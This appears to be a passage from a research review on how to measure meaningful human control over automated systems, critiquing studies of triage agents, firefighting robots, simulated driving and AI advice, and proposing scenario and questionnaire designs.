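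*Moral control* is the ability to make the team act on one's own moral values. The researchers measured it by comparing decisions with what the participant had said about age, gender, marital status and profession. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1. The participant's score for the round was the average over 16 patients.

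Normative and moral control both resemble the tracking condition, since each concerns whether the team's behaviour follows someone's reasons, though they differ in whose reasons those are. Neither covers much of the tracing condition. The researchers asked participants whether they felt responsible for the patients, but counted the answer towards a separate scale for *moral load*, the effort and discomfort of making moral choices.

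### The people who could not intervene felt no less in control

| Measure | Did it differ between designs? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated control | No (χ² = 6.17) | No reliable difference |
| Contentment with decisions | No (χ² = 3.74) | Lowest in the autonomous design, but not significantly |
| Moral load | Yes (χ² = 9.44, p < 0.05) | Lower in the autonomous design than in all others |
| Liking the task | Yes (χ² = 10.3) | Lowest in the autonomous design |
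| Finding the task believable | Yes (χ² = 9.46) | Lowest in the autonomous design |
| Compliance with guidelines | Yes (F(3,60) = 18.79, p < 0.05) | Highest in the divided design, lowest in the baseline |
| Compliance with own moral values | No (F(3,18) = 2.49, p = 0.09) | Near zero everywhere |
| Surviving patients | Yes (F(3,18) = 33.7, p < 0.01) | Most in the advice and divided designs |

The χ² values come from Friedman tests, which rank the conditions within each participant and check whether the same conditions consistently rank high or low. The printed p-values for liking and believability are both below 0.001, but the test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.006 and 0.009, which are still significant.

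The first row is the most surprising. Ratings of felt control did not differ significantly between the baseline, in which participants made every decision, and the autonomous design, in which they could not change any. A measure of felt control would be expected to show a difference that large. The statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10 with 19 people in the analysis, so the experiment may have missed a real effect. Alternatively, participants may have felt in control because the agent was using their own stated values.

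But the wording of the statements offers a simpler explanation. Participants rated whether they found it hard to keep an overview of patients and resources, felt time pressure, and had made appropriate decisions for most patients, and whether their decisions had led to a good distribution of care. No statement mentions control. Someone who watches a competent agent do all the work may feel little time pressure and approve of the result, and would then get a high score for control without having had any. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a participant could have felt little control over the agent and still have judged that it distributed the care well, or could have answered only about their own decisions.

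The average contentment rating of 3.1 is similarly weak evidence that participants felt in control of the team's decisions, although the researchers interpret it that way. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 like the others, 3.1 is almost exactly the midpoint, and people can be content with a decision they had no part in.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that their measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to detect differences between team designs. They cite the lower engagement, believability and moral load in the autonomous design, and a greater but not statistically significant tendency to be discontent with the agent's decisions. The other differences are real, but liking a task or finding it believable differs from feeling in control of it. The researchers found no effect on the two measures they had assigned to subjective control.

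The moral load questions came from a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, which used a single questionnaire of eight statements to measure experienced control. The later triage experiment used close versions of all eight but divided them into two scales. The statements about overview, time pressure and good decisions became "subjective control". Those about feeling responsible, facing inconclusive guidelines, making choices one would avoid in real life, and feeling uncomfortable became "moral load". If the researchers had kept all eight together, they might have found that experienced control did respond to team design. The claim of sensitivity therefore has some support, but it depends on where one draws the line between control and moral load. The drop in moral load may also include a drop in felt responsibility, which matters for tracing, but it is impossible to tell from an average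 of four answers.

Van der Waa and colleagues had meant the eight statements only as prompts for interviews, and the interviews revealed reactions that the ratings later missed. In November 2020, seven health professionals tried an earlier version of the same team designs, thinking aloud as they worked. All seven found the autonomous design uncomfortable and objected to being unable to overrule the agent. They did not feel responsible for its decisions. One said they did not feel part of a team because they had no role in the decisions. Five of the six who tried the divided design struggled to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because they could no longer use any bed the agent filled. With only seven participants and a fixed order of conditions, the interviews cannot establish how common such reactions are, but they suggest that lay participants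 might also have reported a loss of control if asked about it directly.

### Does following the guidelines show control?

Of the measures, compliance with the guidelines varied most clearly with team design. Teams complied in 54% of decisions overall. Compliance was highest when the human and agent divided the patients, second highest when the agent gave advice, and lowest in the baseline. The autonomous design did not differ significantly from the baseline (t(20) = 1.57).

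A compliance score measures what the team did without showing whether the participant controlled it. If an agent knew the expert's verdict on every patient and applied it while the participant was out of the room, compliance would be as high as the number of beds allowed, even though the participant had controlled nothing.

The autonomous agent in the experiment followed the guidelines only about as often as an unaided beginner, which removes the most serious worry about these data, but the baseline raises another. In that round, people decided alone and had full authority over every patient, yet they had the lowest score for normative control, statistically indistinguishable from that of people who could not intervene at all. If the score measured control, this would mean that full authority gave people no more control than having no authority. The score more plausibly reflects how well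 the team applied the guidelines, which depends on skill and practice as well as control. Participants had never done triage before the baseline round, but they had some practice by the later rounds.

The high scores in the other two designs are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the advice design, a participant who accepted every recommendation might comply more often without exercising much judgement. Many of the professionals in the 2021 study treated a conflicting recommendation as a sign that they should change their minds. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best," but the advice came from the answers of ten non-experts. In the divided design, some of the compliant decisions were the agent's own. The agent's rule cannot explain the whole improvement, because the same rule did no better than the baseline when the agent handled every patient. Perhaps the agent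 handled clear cases well and left participants the cases where human judgement helped. Separate compliance scores for the agent's patients and the participants' patients would help settle this.

Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a system may follow the norms by coincidence, so compliance is only a "weak measure" that correlates with normative control without proving it. They add that sustained compliance usually does demonstrate control, especially if other evidence supports it, such as the participant's own explanation of the decisions. The first point is right, but the second assumes that an agent has no reliable way of complying by itself, and that assumption becomes less safe as agents get better at following rules. The kind of test that tracking requires would help. If the researchers changed the guidelines between rounds and told only the participant, a team under normative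 control should change its decisions accordingly.

The standard of compliance was also weak because it rested on one expert's judgment. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience spent three hours judging all 64 patient cards, deciding whether intensive care, the ward and home would each comply with the guidelines for each patient. He did not know how many beds were free. If a severely ill but fit patient arrives early, the guidelines prescribe intensive care, but a participant who expects worse cases might choose the ward and keep the bed. This could save more lives and even raise compliance over the whole group, but it would be scored as a violation. The researchers say at one point that participants discovered this strategy, but later acknowledge that they could not tell from the design whether anyone used it. They also attribute the low overall compliance of 54% to the shortage,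 since strict compliance was often impossible with so few beds. They recommend having several experts judge decisions in context, which would take much more work.

Survival does not depend on the nurse, so it gives a partial check. More simulated patients survived in the advice and divided designs than in the baseline or autonomous designs. But the researchers wrote the health model to give plausible feedback and do not claim that it is medically valid. And as with compliance, good results may come from a good agent.

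### Why moral control came out at zero

On a scale from −1 to +1, average moral scores were −0.02 in the baseline, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 in the divided design and −0.14 in the autonomous one. Together, they did not differ from zero. The researchers say participants may have had no moral views on such matters, or a card with a photograph may stir too little emotion. But they mainly blame how they elicited values, because asking in the abstract whether married people should have priority does not make anyone think hard about it. They would now prefer dialogue or immersive situations where people reveal their preferences through their actions.

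This explanation is plausible for the rounds in which participants decided, but it cannot explain the slightly negative score in the autonomous design. There, the agent calculated its decisions partly from the same answers that the researchers later used for scoring, however shallow those answers were.

The scoring method is therefore probably also at fault, because it ignores how ill the patient is. A married patient with mild symptoms should be sent home by almost any standard, but the method counts this as a decision against the values of a participant who favours married people. In the agent's rule, marital status could change a patient's score by at most 0.2 points, while symptoms were worth between 1 and 3 points. Personal values could affect the decision only in borderline cases, so averaging over all 16 patients would hide their effect. A better measure would compare pairs of patients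 who are medically alike but differ in one social characteristic, and record who gets the last bed.

### Asking experts how to measure control of a firefighting robot

The Rotterdam fire brigade uses robots to explore buildings that are too dangerous for people and to extinguish fires in them. Firefighters mostly steer these robots remotely. If the robots become more autonomous, someone has to determine which decisions they may make, such as whether to send people into a burning building to rescue a victim.

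*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) discusses how one might measure control over such a robot. Its data come from a single online focus group of about 90 minutes, not from an experiment with operators. The participants were five experts on MHC from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. The researchers presented six deliberately provocative statements about measurement, recorded the discussion and analysed it for themes.

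The intended team design is *dynamic task allocation*, in which the robot estimates how morally sensitive a decision is, hands sensitive decisions to the human and makes the others itself. The human can reverse the allocation at any time. The robot may misjudge a sensitive situation and keep the decision. If the human then steps in, that is a hit, and if not, it is a miss. Stepping in when the situation is harmless is a false alarm. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions and the operator takes back six of them, along with nine harmless ones. The *hit rate* is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The *true discovery rate*, the share of interventions that were necessary, is 6 out of 15, or 40%.

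Two of the five experts thought that the hit rate matters for MHC but the true discovery rate does not, because an operator who intervenes too often at least keeps the responsibility. All five wanted to know why an operator missed a sensitive decision. The robot may have flooded the operator with messages, the operator may lack experience, or the system may have given them no way to notice it. These causes call for different remedies and may make different people responsible.

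Most of the experts also doubted that outcomes show whether a person has control, since someone in control can still make a mistake. They thought outcomes over many situations could serve as indirect evidence, but that a single outcome might mislead. Their view matches the caution about compliance in the triage experiment. Most of the experts had themselves published on measuring MHC.

Based on the discussion, Verhagen and colleagues proposed adapting the cascade approach of Calvert and others to firefighting. The method scores how far someone exerts operational control, is involved, understands and can interact with the system, and understands their moral responsibility. Each step can lower the running score but never raise it, so the weakest aspect determines the result. The original scores were judgements, some of which the 2024 proposal replaces with tests during a simulation. Researchers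 would pause the task at random moments and quiz operators about the situation and the robot to measure how well they follow what is going on. They would record hits and misses, and afterwards interview operators about responsibility and the reasons for their misses.

The experts preferred to look at the separate scores, because combining them loses information. For example, an operator who fails only because of overload could get a lower total than one who is mediocre at several things, but might be easier to help.

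### Brutus, Titus and 72 participants

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, put much of the proposal into practice. They recruited 72 people, nearly all under 35, from their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised two simulated robots, Brutus and Titus, in two burning office buildings with 14 rooms each. Each task lasted up to 15 minutes. The team had to find and rescue victims and make some morally sensitive decisions, such as whether to put out a fire before evacuating someone or whether to send in firefighters.

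The agents needed a way to estimate sensitivity. The researchers consulted the Rotterdam fire brigade about which facts matter and then asked 54 people to rate situations from 0 to 6. They fitted a regression for each type of decision. For sending in firefighters to rescue someone, it was:

$$M = 6.47 - 0.050\,R - 1.91\,T_l - 0.48\,D_s$$

M is the predicted sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T_l is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, D_s is 1 if the victim is close to the fire source, and each is 0 otherwise. If 50 minutes are left, the temperature is high and the victim is far from the fire source, M is 6.47 − 2.5 = 3.97. With 20 minutes left instead, M rises to 5.47.

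The less autonomous agent made every decision up to a sensitivity of 3.5 itself and passed the rest to the participant. The more autonomous agent did the same with a threshold of 5.0. At a sensitivity of 3.97, only the less autonomous agent would therefore pass on the decision, while at 5.47 both would. The researchers chose thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which survey respondents on average stopped being comfortable with a machine deciding. In practice, the less autonomous agent passed 71% of decisions to participants, and the more autonomous one 19%.

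Every participant worked with both agents but saw only one type of explanation. Some saw only the situation, the options, the allocation and the predicted sensitivity. Others also saw either how much each fact had contributed to the prediction or the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The researchers calculated a single MHC score for each participant and agent. It is the lowest of five parts, all converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

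| Part | How the researchers measured it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exertion of operational control | Seven statements on time pressure, overview, comfort and the like | Subjective |
| Involvement | Quiz about the situation during pauses | Objective |
| Understanding of the agent | Quiz about the agent during pauses | Objective |
| Interaction with the agent | Share of correct interventions and non-interventions | Objective |
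| Understanding of moral responsibility | Two questions on the participant's and the agent's responsibility | Subjective |

The average score was 50.6% with the less autonomous agent and 46.9% with the more autonomous one. This difference was significant (F = 4.98, p < 0.05), and the researchers had predicted it before the experiment. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the score (p = 0.17).

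A gap of under four percentage points is small for agents that differed so much, and part of it may come from the scoring. To get full marks for interaction with the more autonomous agent, participants had to take back decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0, which they did in only 27% of cases. The less autonomous agent already handed over everything in that range, so a participant who never changed the allocation would get full marks. Interaction was the weakest part in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent and in 1% with the less autonomous one. This scoring is defensible because a design that demands less of the operator may be better, but it means the score partly reflects the agent's design rather than what the participant did.

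The survey part shows the opposite pattern. It uses seven statements adapted from the same 2021 questionnaire that supplied the triage ratings, but on a single scale called operational control. It was the weakest part in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 12% with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues attribute this to the heavier mental demands of making more decisions. Giving people more control can therefore lower their score for control on this scale.

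Understanding of the agent was the weakest part most often, in 39% of cases. The quiz had eight questions per task, each with four possible answers. Some were useful, such as when the agent would hand over a decision, but others were about which victim it had found in which room. A participant's entire score for meaningful human control could therefore depend on remembering that the agent had found an injured man in office 12.

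### When explanations changed behaviour but not opinions

The most useful finding for comparing perception with behaviour concerns agreement with the agents' allocations, which the researchers measured separately from the combined score. The objective measure was the share of allocations that participants left unchanged, and the subjective measure was the average of their agreement and comfort ratings.

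Both the behavioural measure and the ratings were higher with the less autonomous agent (F = 28.63, p < 0.0001 for behaviour and F = 7.64, p < 0.01 for ratings). Explanations, however, affected only behaviour. Participants who saw possible consequences overrode the agents more often than the others (F = 3.81, p < 0.05), mainly by taking decisions for themselves, but their ratings of agreement were no lower (F = 0.23). A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. The effect on behaviour was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 between explanation and type of intervention, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

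Verhagen and colleagues interpret the extra interventions as people taking more moral responsibility. Interviews with a subset of 22 participants offer some support. Those who had seen explanations of consequences mentioned control and responsibility five times as a reason for taking over, while those given the basic explanation did not mention it. Still, the objective measure is ambiguous. The researchers welcome high agreement with the less autonomous agent as a sign that people like to be involved, but also welcome low agreement after explanations of consequences as a sign that people take responsibility. Both readings may be true, but the agreement rate alone can't establish either, because someone who leaves an allocation alone may have considered and approved it or may not have been paying attention.

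Attention was limited. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents, although one let them make almost four times as large a share of the decisions as the other. Of these 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 the more autonomous one, and 5 neither. The researchers conclude that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy, but the 22 are less than a third of all participants, though a majority of those who noticed a difference. Participants also had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, which covers qualities such as being ethical and sincere, while their trust in the agents' competence did not differ.

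### Comparing designs and relating measures

Both experiments collected subjective and objective data from the same people, and both mainly show which team design scores higher on each type of measure. Comparing average scores cannot show whether felt control is correlated with recorded behaviour.

Comparing average ratings and compliance across designs doesn't establish whether people who feel more in control comply more. Suppose that participants rate their control at 3 out of 5 in two designs, while compliance is 45% in one and 65% in the other. Within each design, the people who comply most may feel most in control, or they may feel least in control because they follow rules they would rather break. Felt control and compliance may also be unrelated. All of these possibilities are consistent with the same averages. If ratings and compliance both rise when an agent gives advice, the advice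 may have raised each for a separate reason, and three or four designs provide only three or four averages to compare.

To relate the measures, researchers have to match each rating with the behaviour it refers to, as George and colleagues did for every automated drive in their simulator. The same could be done with data from the triage experiment. Its 21 participants rated their contentment with four decisions in each of four rounds, 336 in all, and the nurse had already judged every possible decision for each patient. Matching the ratings with the nurse's judgements would show whether participants were less content with decisions that broke the guidelines. It might also identify decisions that participants were happy with even though they broke the guidelines. In some of these cases, someone may have deliberately kept a bed free for a sicker patient.

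The firefighting data are less suited to linking perceptions with objective measures. The computer logged every override, but participants gave their ratings only once, at the end of a task with many decisions. The combined MHC score cannot help either, because it already mixes the two kinds of measure. If a participant scores 0.4 on the quiz about the agent and 0.6 on the survey, the combined score is 0.4, and it stays 0.4 if the survey score rises to 0.9. To find out how felt control relates to the other measures, one would have to separate the score into its five parts and compare them for each participant.

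## What kind of scenario puts human control to the test?

If the car does what the driver wants throughout a drive, researchers cannot tell from that drive whether the car is tracking the driver's reasons. They learn just as little about felt control, because the driver may report full control and nothing in the recording could show otherwise.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have the same problem. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers point out that when a participant's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already held the same view, so these cases don't count as evidence about reliance. If a participant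 and the AI initially agree on 80 of 100 patients, only the other 20 can show whether the participant relies on the AI.

Drivers can't say what they want before every turn of the wheel. Researchers can get around this by staging a conflict in which the operator's wishes are hardly in doubt, as with the motorcyclist whom no participant wanted to hit. In milder conflicts, where sensible drivers might want different things, researchers have to ask the operator, preferably before the operator sees what the machine does.

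Agreement about an action can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Suppose a car and its driver both slow down outside a school, the driver because a child is standing at the kerb and the car because it has detected a speed-limit sign. Only a second drive, with the child but without the sign, would show that the car does not respond to the child. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes alignment in decisions from alignment in reasoning. It also cites evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the same is true of people who supervise machines, repeated agreement could make them less likely to notice when the machine's reasons differ from their own.

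### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The six-step recipe from the simulator experiment starts with a possible conflict in beliefs, desires or intentions. For a machine, "beliefs" is shorthand for what its sensors and software register, "desires" for the goals and priorities its designers gave it, and "intentions" for the plan it is carrying out.

In a conflict of beliefs, the driver and the car both aim to avoid obstacles, but only one has detected the obstacle ahead. In a conflict of desires, both perceive the road in the same way, but the driver is late and wants to go faster, while the designers set the car to be cautious. In a conflict of intentions, both have detected a slow lorry and aim to pass it safely, but the driver wants to overtake now and the car is waiting for the next gap.

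Conflicts of beliefs, desires and intentions can all leave the same trace in the data, a driver pulling at the wheel. Researchers can check which conflict they have created by seeing which remedy ends it. Showing the driver what the car has detected, or alerting the car to the obstacle, should end a conflict of beliefs. It will not end a conflict of desires, which continues until somebody settles whose priorities count. A conflict of intentions may end as soon as one party signals its plan, because the other may accept it.

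The choice of conflict also affects what the experiment can test about meaningful human control. A conflict of beliefs mainly tests whether the human and the machine have compatible beliefs about the situation. Tracking is tested more directly by a conflict of desires, which shows whose reasons the system follows when both agree on the facts. The scarcity of beds in the triage experiment comes closest to a conflict of desires.

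### Who is right, and by what standard?

The human was always right about the motorcyclist, so a participant who took the wheel at every opportunity, without looking, would have done well at the critical moment. To distinguish judgement from a habit of intervening, a scenario also needs cases in which the automation is right and the operator is inclined to overrule it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and act on the difference. Participants can't show that ability if all the advice is wrong.

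Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme from earlier work that separates four outcomes:

| Who is right at first | The person keeps their own judgement | The person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| The AI | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If a study stages only conflicts in which the human is right, the bottom row stays empty. Adding conflicts in which the machine is right requires more than extra trials, because an operator who correctly holds back looks the same in the recording as an inattentive one. The researcher then needs another sign of attention, such as the answer to a question asked right after the event.

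It may also be unclear what "right" means. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards. Under *outcome-graded reliance*, people rely appropriately if they accept recommendations that turn out to be correct and reject those that turn out to be wrong. Under *strategy-graded reliance*, they rely appropriately if they defer whenever the AI can be expected to do better than they would. Suppose a car detects 95 of every 100 cyclists in fog and its driver detects 80. If the driver leaves detection to the car and it misses a cyclist, the driver relied too much by the first standard but appropriately by the second, because the car was more likely to detect the cyclist.

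The paper argues against the first standard because it depends on how things happen to turn out. The choice of standard hardly matters when the automation fails at the same kind of moment in every drive, since participants soon have good reason to expect the failure. When failures are mixed with successes, the standards give different results, and grading participants' strategy is fair only if they know roughly how reliable the automation is.

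### Warnings, surprises and the number of failures

An automation failure can be silent or announced by an alarm or a request to take over, and performance can differ greatly between the two. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which 75% of participants could not stop the car from leaving its lane after the automation switched off without warning. Explicit requests to take over produce better reactions. In another experiment the review covers, a warning to watch for hazards was not enough on its own.

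Liu and He (2026) note in *From Awareness to Intent* that research has mostly dealt with takeover requests and less with silent failures. They tested different displays, projected into the view of the road, with 48 drivers in a simulator whose automation missed a hazard. Their analysis suggests that drivers' awareness of the situation was important to how the displays improved takeovers.

A silent failure tests human control more severely than one with an alarm, but the results are harder to interpret. A late response may mean that the driver did not notice the problem, noticed it and hesitated, or acted at once but could not overcome the force on the wheel. An alarm removes the first possibility, so it isolates the driver's ability and authority to act. But it also removes much of the conflict between driver and car, because the system has already detected that the driver should take over.

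Warning participants about possible failures makes them more alert, but telling them nothing would be worse for a study of meaningful human control. An operator who has never heard of the system's limits doesn't meet the tracing condition, so the experiment would test a system that already lacked meaningful human control. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants what kinds of error can happen, but not when or how often.

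George and colleagues told their drivers that the automation "may falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions". Taken literally, this warning describes a car that reacts to objects that are not there, but the car in the experiment behaved as if it had missed a real motorcyclist. The instruction to intervene probably mattered more than the wording of the warning.

The frequency of failures affects both how realistic the experiment is and how long it takes. Eight failures in just under 14 minutes of automated driving will train anyone to be vigilant, but this rate gave the researchers 192 failures from 24 drivers in about five and a half hours. At one failure an hour, closer to what an inattentive driver might face on a real road, the same number would take 192 hours. Giving each driver only one failure would preserve the surprise, but the researchers could then no longer compare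 the same driver's ratings after different failures.

Adding uneventful drives and harmless disagreements makes the next failure harder to predict, but it does not stop people from changing over the session. After registering their plan, von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated contact with the AI could shift participants' first answers about a patient, before they had seen its advice on that patient, so they added trial position to their analysis. In a driving study, only the first failure can come as a real surprise, so it deserves separate analysis.

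### Moral dilemmas or everyday friction?

Most disagreements between people and machines are small, such as when a car brakes a little late or drives closer to a cyclist than its driver would. A moral dilemma like who should get the last intensive-care bed makes the human's reasons much more visible, and participants are more likely to think about responsibility when a life depends on the answer.

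*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer, so researchers cannot count correct answers and have to rely on the participant's own values instead. Those values proved hard to determine in the triage experiment and may also change during a session. The same paper cites work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even though the advice was inconsistent. If researchers ask for a participant's view only after the machine has made its proposal, they may record the machine's influence as the participant's conviction.

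Everyday friction produces many more events per hour, and researchers can measure the result in centimetres and seconds. But a driver who finds the car slightly too close to the kerb may not bother to correct it, and people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. When little is at stake, then, not intervening is weak evidence of agreement. Some everyday situations avoid this problem because the discomfort falls on somebody else, as when a car makes a routine pass with half a metre to spare and frightens a cyclist.

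### Realism against repeatability

Fixing the speed in the motorcyclist experiment gave every driver the same steering problem, but it also prevented them from braking, which many drivers would do first. George and colleagues acknowledge that people who have to manage both speed and steering may judge their control differently.

They nevertheless consider their simulator more realistic than the firefighting task of Verhagen and colleagues, in which participants chose between separate actions on a screen. Steering is continuous, like most real driving. Separate choices are easier to match with ratings, because each has a clear beginning and a small set of alternatives. Researchers need continuous control to study how resistance at the wheel feels, but they can use separate choices to study which decisions people refuse to leave to a machine.

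### What a scenario leaves untested

To test meaningful human control, a scenario must include something that tests each of its four properties. For shared representations, it needs a fact that one party might not know. For ability and authority, it needs a reason to intervene and enough time to do so. For a link to a responsible human, it needs at least someone who could be answerable.

The simulated car followed a path fixed in advance, so it had no changing representations or intentions that George and colleagues could compare with the driver's. They also could not trace responsibility afterwards, because investigators trace it through design records, training and instructions, and a 100-second drive contains none of these.

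The study did not test the moral operational design domain because both control modes shared it, so even a badly chosen domain would not have shown up as a difference between them. To test this property, researchers have to vary it. They could have one version of a car drive itself past a school at closing time and another version that hands control to the driver there. They could also take a car across the domain's boundary mid-drive and record whether the driver notices.

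The scenario also determines whose control is tested. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a research group under NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel regards meaningful human control of military AI as part of a complex socio-technical system and advises against treating it as a simple attribute. By that standard, a scenario with one operator and one drone covers only a small part of the subject. It would also have to include the commander who set the rules of engagement and the engineers who chose the training data, or at least vary their decisions between conditions.

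### An invented example: the delivery robot and the white cane

In this invented example, a company's delivery robots travel along city pavements at 6 km/h. One remote operator supervises six of them through a map and live camera feeds, and can stop any robot, change how much space it keeps around itself, or steer it manually.

One robot is 20 metres from a person holding a white cane at the edge of a three-metre-wide pavement. The robot's software has detected a pedestrian but not the cane. It plans to pass 40 centimetres from the person, the distance it keeps from people who can see it coming. If it had detected the cane, it would leave 1.5 metres, and the pavement is wide enough for that. The operator can see the cane in the camera picture and has 12 seconds to act.

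This is a silent conflict of beliefs in which the human is right. Small changes produce the other types:

| Version | What the robot does | What the operator wants |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Misses the cane and plans to pass at 40 cm | To leave 1.5 m |
| Desires | Registers the cane but plans to pass at 40 cm, because the company put speed first | To leave 1.5 m, even if the parcel is late |
| Intentions | Registers the cane and starts to pass at 1.5 m | To wait until the person has moved on |
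| Machine right | Waits behind the person because a cyclist is coming up from the rear | To steer round at once, since the cyclist is outside the camera picture |

The company is considering two designs. In the *veto* design, the robot displays its planned path and follows it unless the operator intervenes. In the *consent* design, the robot stops and asks for the operator's approval before passing within one metre of a pedestrian. The consent design gives the operator more time and an explicit decision, but on a busy street it could produce so many requests that the operator approves them out of habit.

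Each participant completes six five-minute runs with each design, in mixed order. Two of the six include the missed cane, two include the hidden cyclist, and two have no conflict. In the runs without conflict, a robot also meets someone with a white cane and leaves plenty of room, so that participants can't predict the failure just from seeing a cane.

Both designs operate on the same pavements at the same hours, so comparing them cannot test the moral operational design domain. A further version could test it by requiring the operator to drive every robot manually outside an eye clinic. Before the first run, participants learn that the robots sometimes misjudge people on the pavement and that the operator is responsible for how the robots pass them. They don't learn how often the robots make these mistakes, or that some of the robots' odd-looking decisions will be correct.

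## How are the properties of control turned into questions for the operator?

The log of a run with the delivery robots doesn't show what the operator noticed before stopping a robot, or whether stopping it in time seemed possible, so the researcher has to ask. Few operators could usefully answer "Was this system under meaningful human control?" The researcher therefore has to break the four properties down into things an operator can feel or know and then put those into ordinary words, losing some of the original meaning at each step.

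### From "ability and authority" to a single number

To ask about sufficient ability and authority, George and colleagues used the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The property is much broader than this statement. Authority depends on whether the car lets the driver overrule it, while ability depends on whether the driver has noticed what is going on, knows what to do about it, and has enough time and attention left to do it.

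Psychologists call the noticing part *situation awareness*. *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022), a master's thesis from Delft, adopts a common definition with three levels: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A driver may see the motorcyclist and realise that the car has not detected him, but still misjudge when their paths will cross.

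George and colleagues left out questionnaires on situation awareness and workload to spare the participants, which reduced ability and authority to a general feeling of control. The wording narrows it further, because "I felt" makes the question about what drivers believed rather than what they could do. "Sufficient" also lets each driver decide what the control has to be sufficient for, which might be avoiding a crash or driving in their own style. The driver then has to sum up 103 seconds in a number from 1 to 10. A driver could give a 4 because the wheel was too stiff or because the swerve came as a surprise, and it is impossible to tell which from the rating alone.

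In Zhang's study, participants worked with a robot in a simulated search-and-rescue task in which the effects of their control were delayed. Explanations from the robot improved their situation awareness, especially their ability to predict what would happen next. Participants with better awareness also tended to feel more in control. But the explanations did not significantly raise felt control, so a researcher who asked only about that would have missed that part of the operators' ability had improved. Participants who often played computer games also felt more in control, so ratings of felt control may partly measure familiarity with simulated worlds.

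None of the three statements on shared representations can establish whether the car's representation of the road matched the driver's, because that requires data from the car.

### What "responsible" can mean

The statement on responsibility was "I felt responsible for the driving task when I was using the automated vehicle". A driver who has just missed a motorcyclist by a metre could take "responsible" in several ways:

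| Kind of responsibility | What the driver may be thinking about |
|---|---|
| Causal | Did my steering bring this about? |
| Role | Was it my job to watch for motorcycles? |
| Moral | Would I have deserved blame for a crash? |
| Legal | Would a court have held me liable? |

The answers can differ for the same event. If the car had hit the motorcyclist while the driver's hands were resting on the wheel, the driver might say that the car caused the crash, that watching the road was the driver's job, and that the manufacturer was mostly to blame. Drivers can report only on the link that runs forward in time, which is their awareness that they will have to answer for what happens.

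George and colleagues were aware of most of these distinctions. They used only one statement because they feared that several would confuse or bias the participants, and they relied on the open questions at the end to show how people understood it. The answers suggest that people understood it differently. One participant described responsibility in terms of roles, as a supervisor under traded control and as a driver under shared control. The researchers' list of factors also includes moral and legal accountability.

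The words "for the driving task" probably lead most people to read the statement as being about their role. George and colleagues still interpret the high ratings as a sign that participants felt *morally* responsible in both modes. The ratings cannot support that interpretation, because someone can accept the job of watching the road without accepting the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. Asking about blame directly would be clearer, but might prompt participants to think about it. A researcher could reduce this problem by keeping the single statement after each drive and asking about the separate kinds of responsibility only at the end.

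### One statement or several?

A measure is *reliable* if it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. A single rating is vulnerable to accidents, such as a participant misreading a word or wavering between 6 and 7. If several statements cover the same feeling, some of these errors cancel out. The standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected gain, if the statements are equally good and their errors are independent:

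$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here r₁ is the reliability of one statement, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), and k is the number of statements. If one statement has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 2/2.5 = 0.8.

Noise in the ratings also makes their links to behaviour look weaker. In the simplest case, the expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If felt control and steering effort truly correlate at 0.40, and the measure of effort has a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation is about 0.25 when felt control is measured with one statement of reliability 0.5, and about 0.32 with four such statements. George and colleagues used one statement for each perception, so noise may have hidden some of the 13 predicted links that they didn't find.

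A scale has *construct validity* if its score reflects the thing it is named after. Adding more statements to a scale does not guarantee this. In the triage experiment, a participant could have answered all four statements on the "subjective control" scale consistently without thinking about control.

An average can also hide the failure that meaningful human control is meant to prevent. An operator who rates their authority at 10 and their ability at 2 has the same average as one who rates both at 6, but only the first is in the position of a scapegoat. A scale for meaningful human control would therefore have to report its parts separately.

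Researchers can use established scales for some related concepts. The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand and frustration. For trust in automation, many use a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The Sense of Agency Scale, published by Tapal and colleagues in 2017, measures people's general beliefs about their control over their own actions. These beliefs should hardly change within an hour, so the scale is better suited to describing participants than to comparing two drives. Dong and colleagues developed a Sense of Control Scale in 2015, which others have since used to compare ways of operating a machine.

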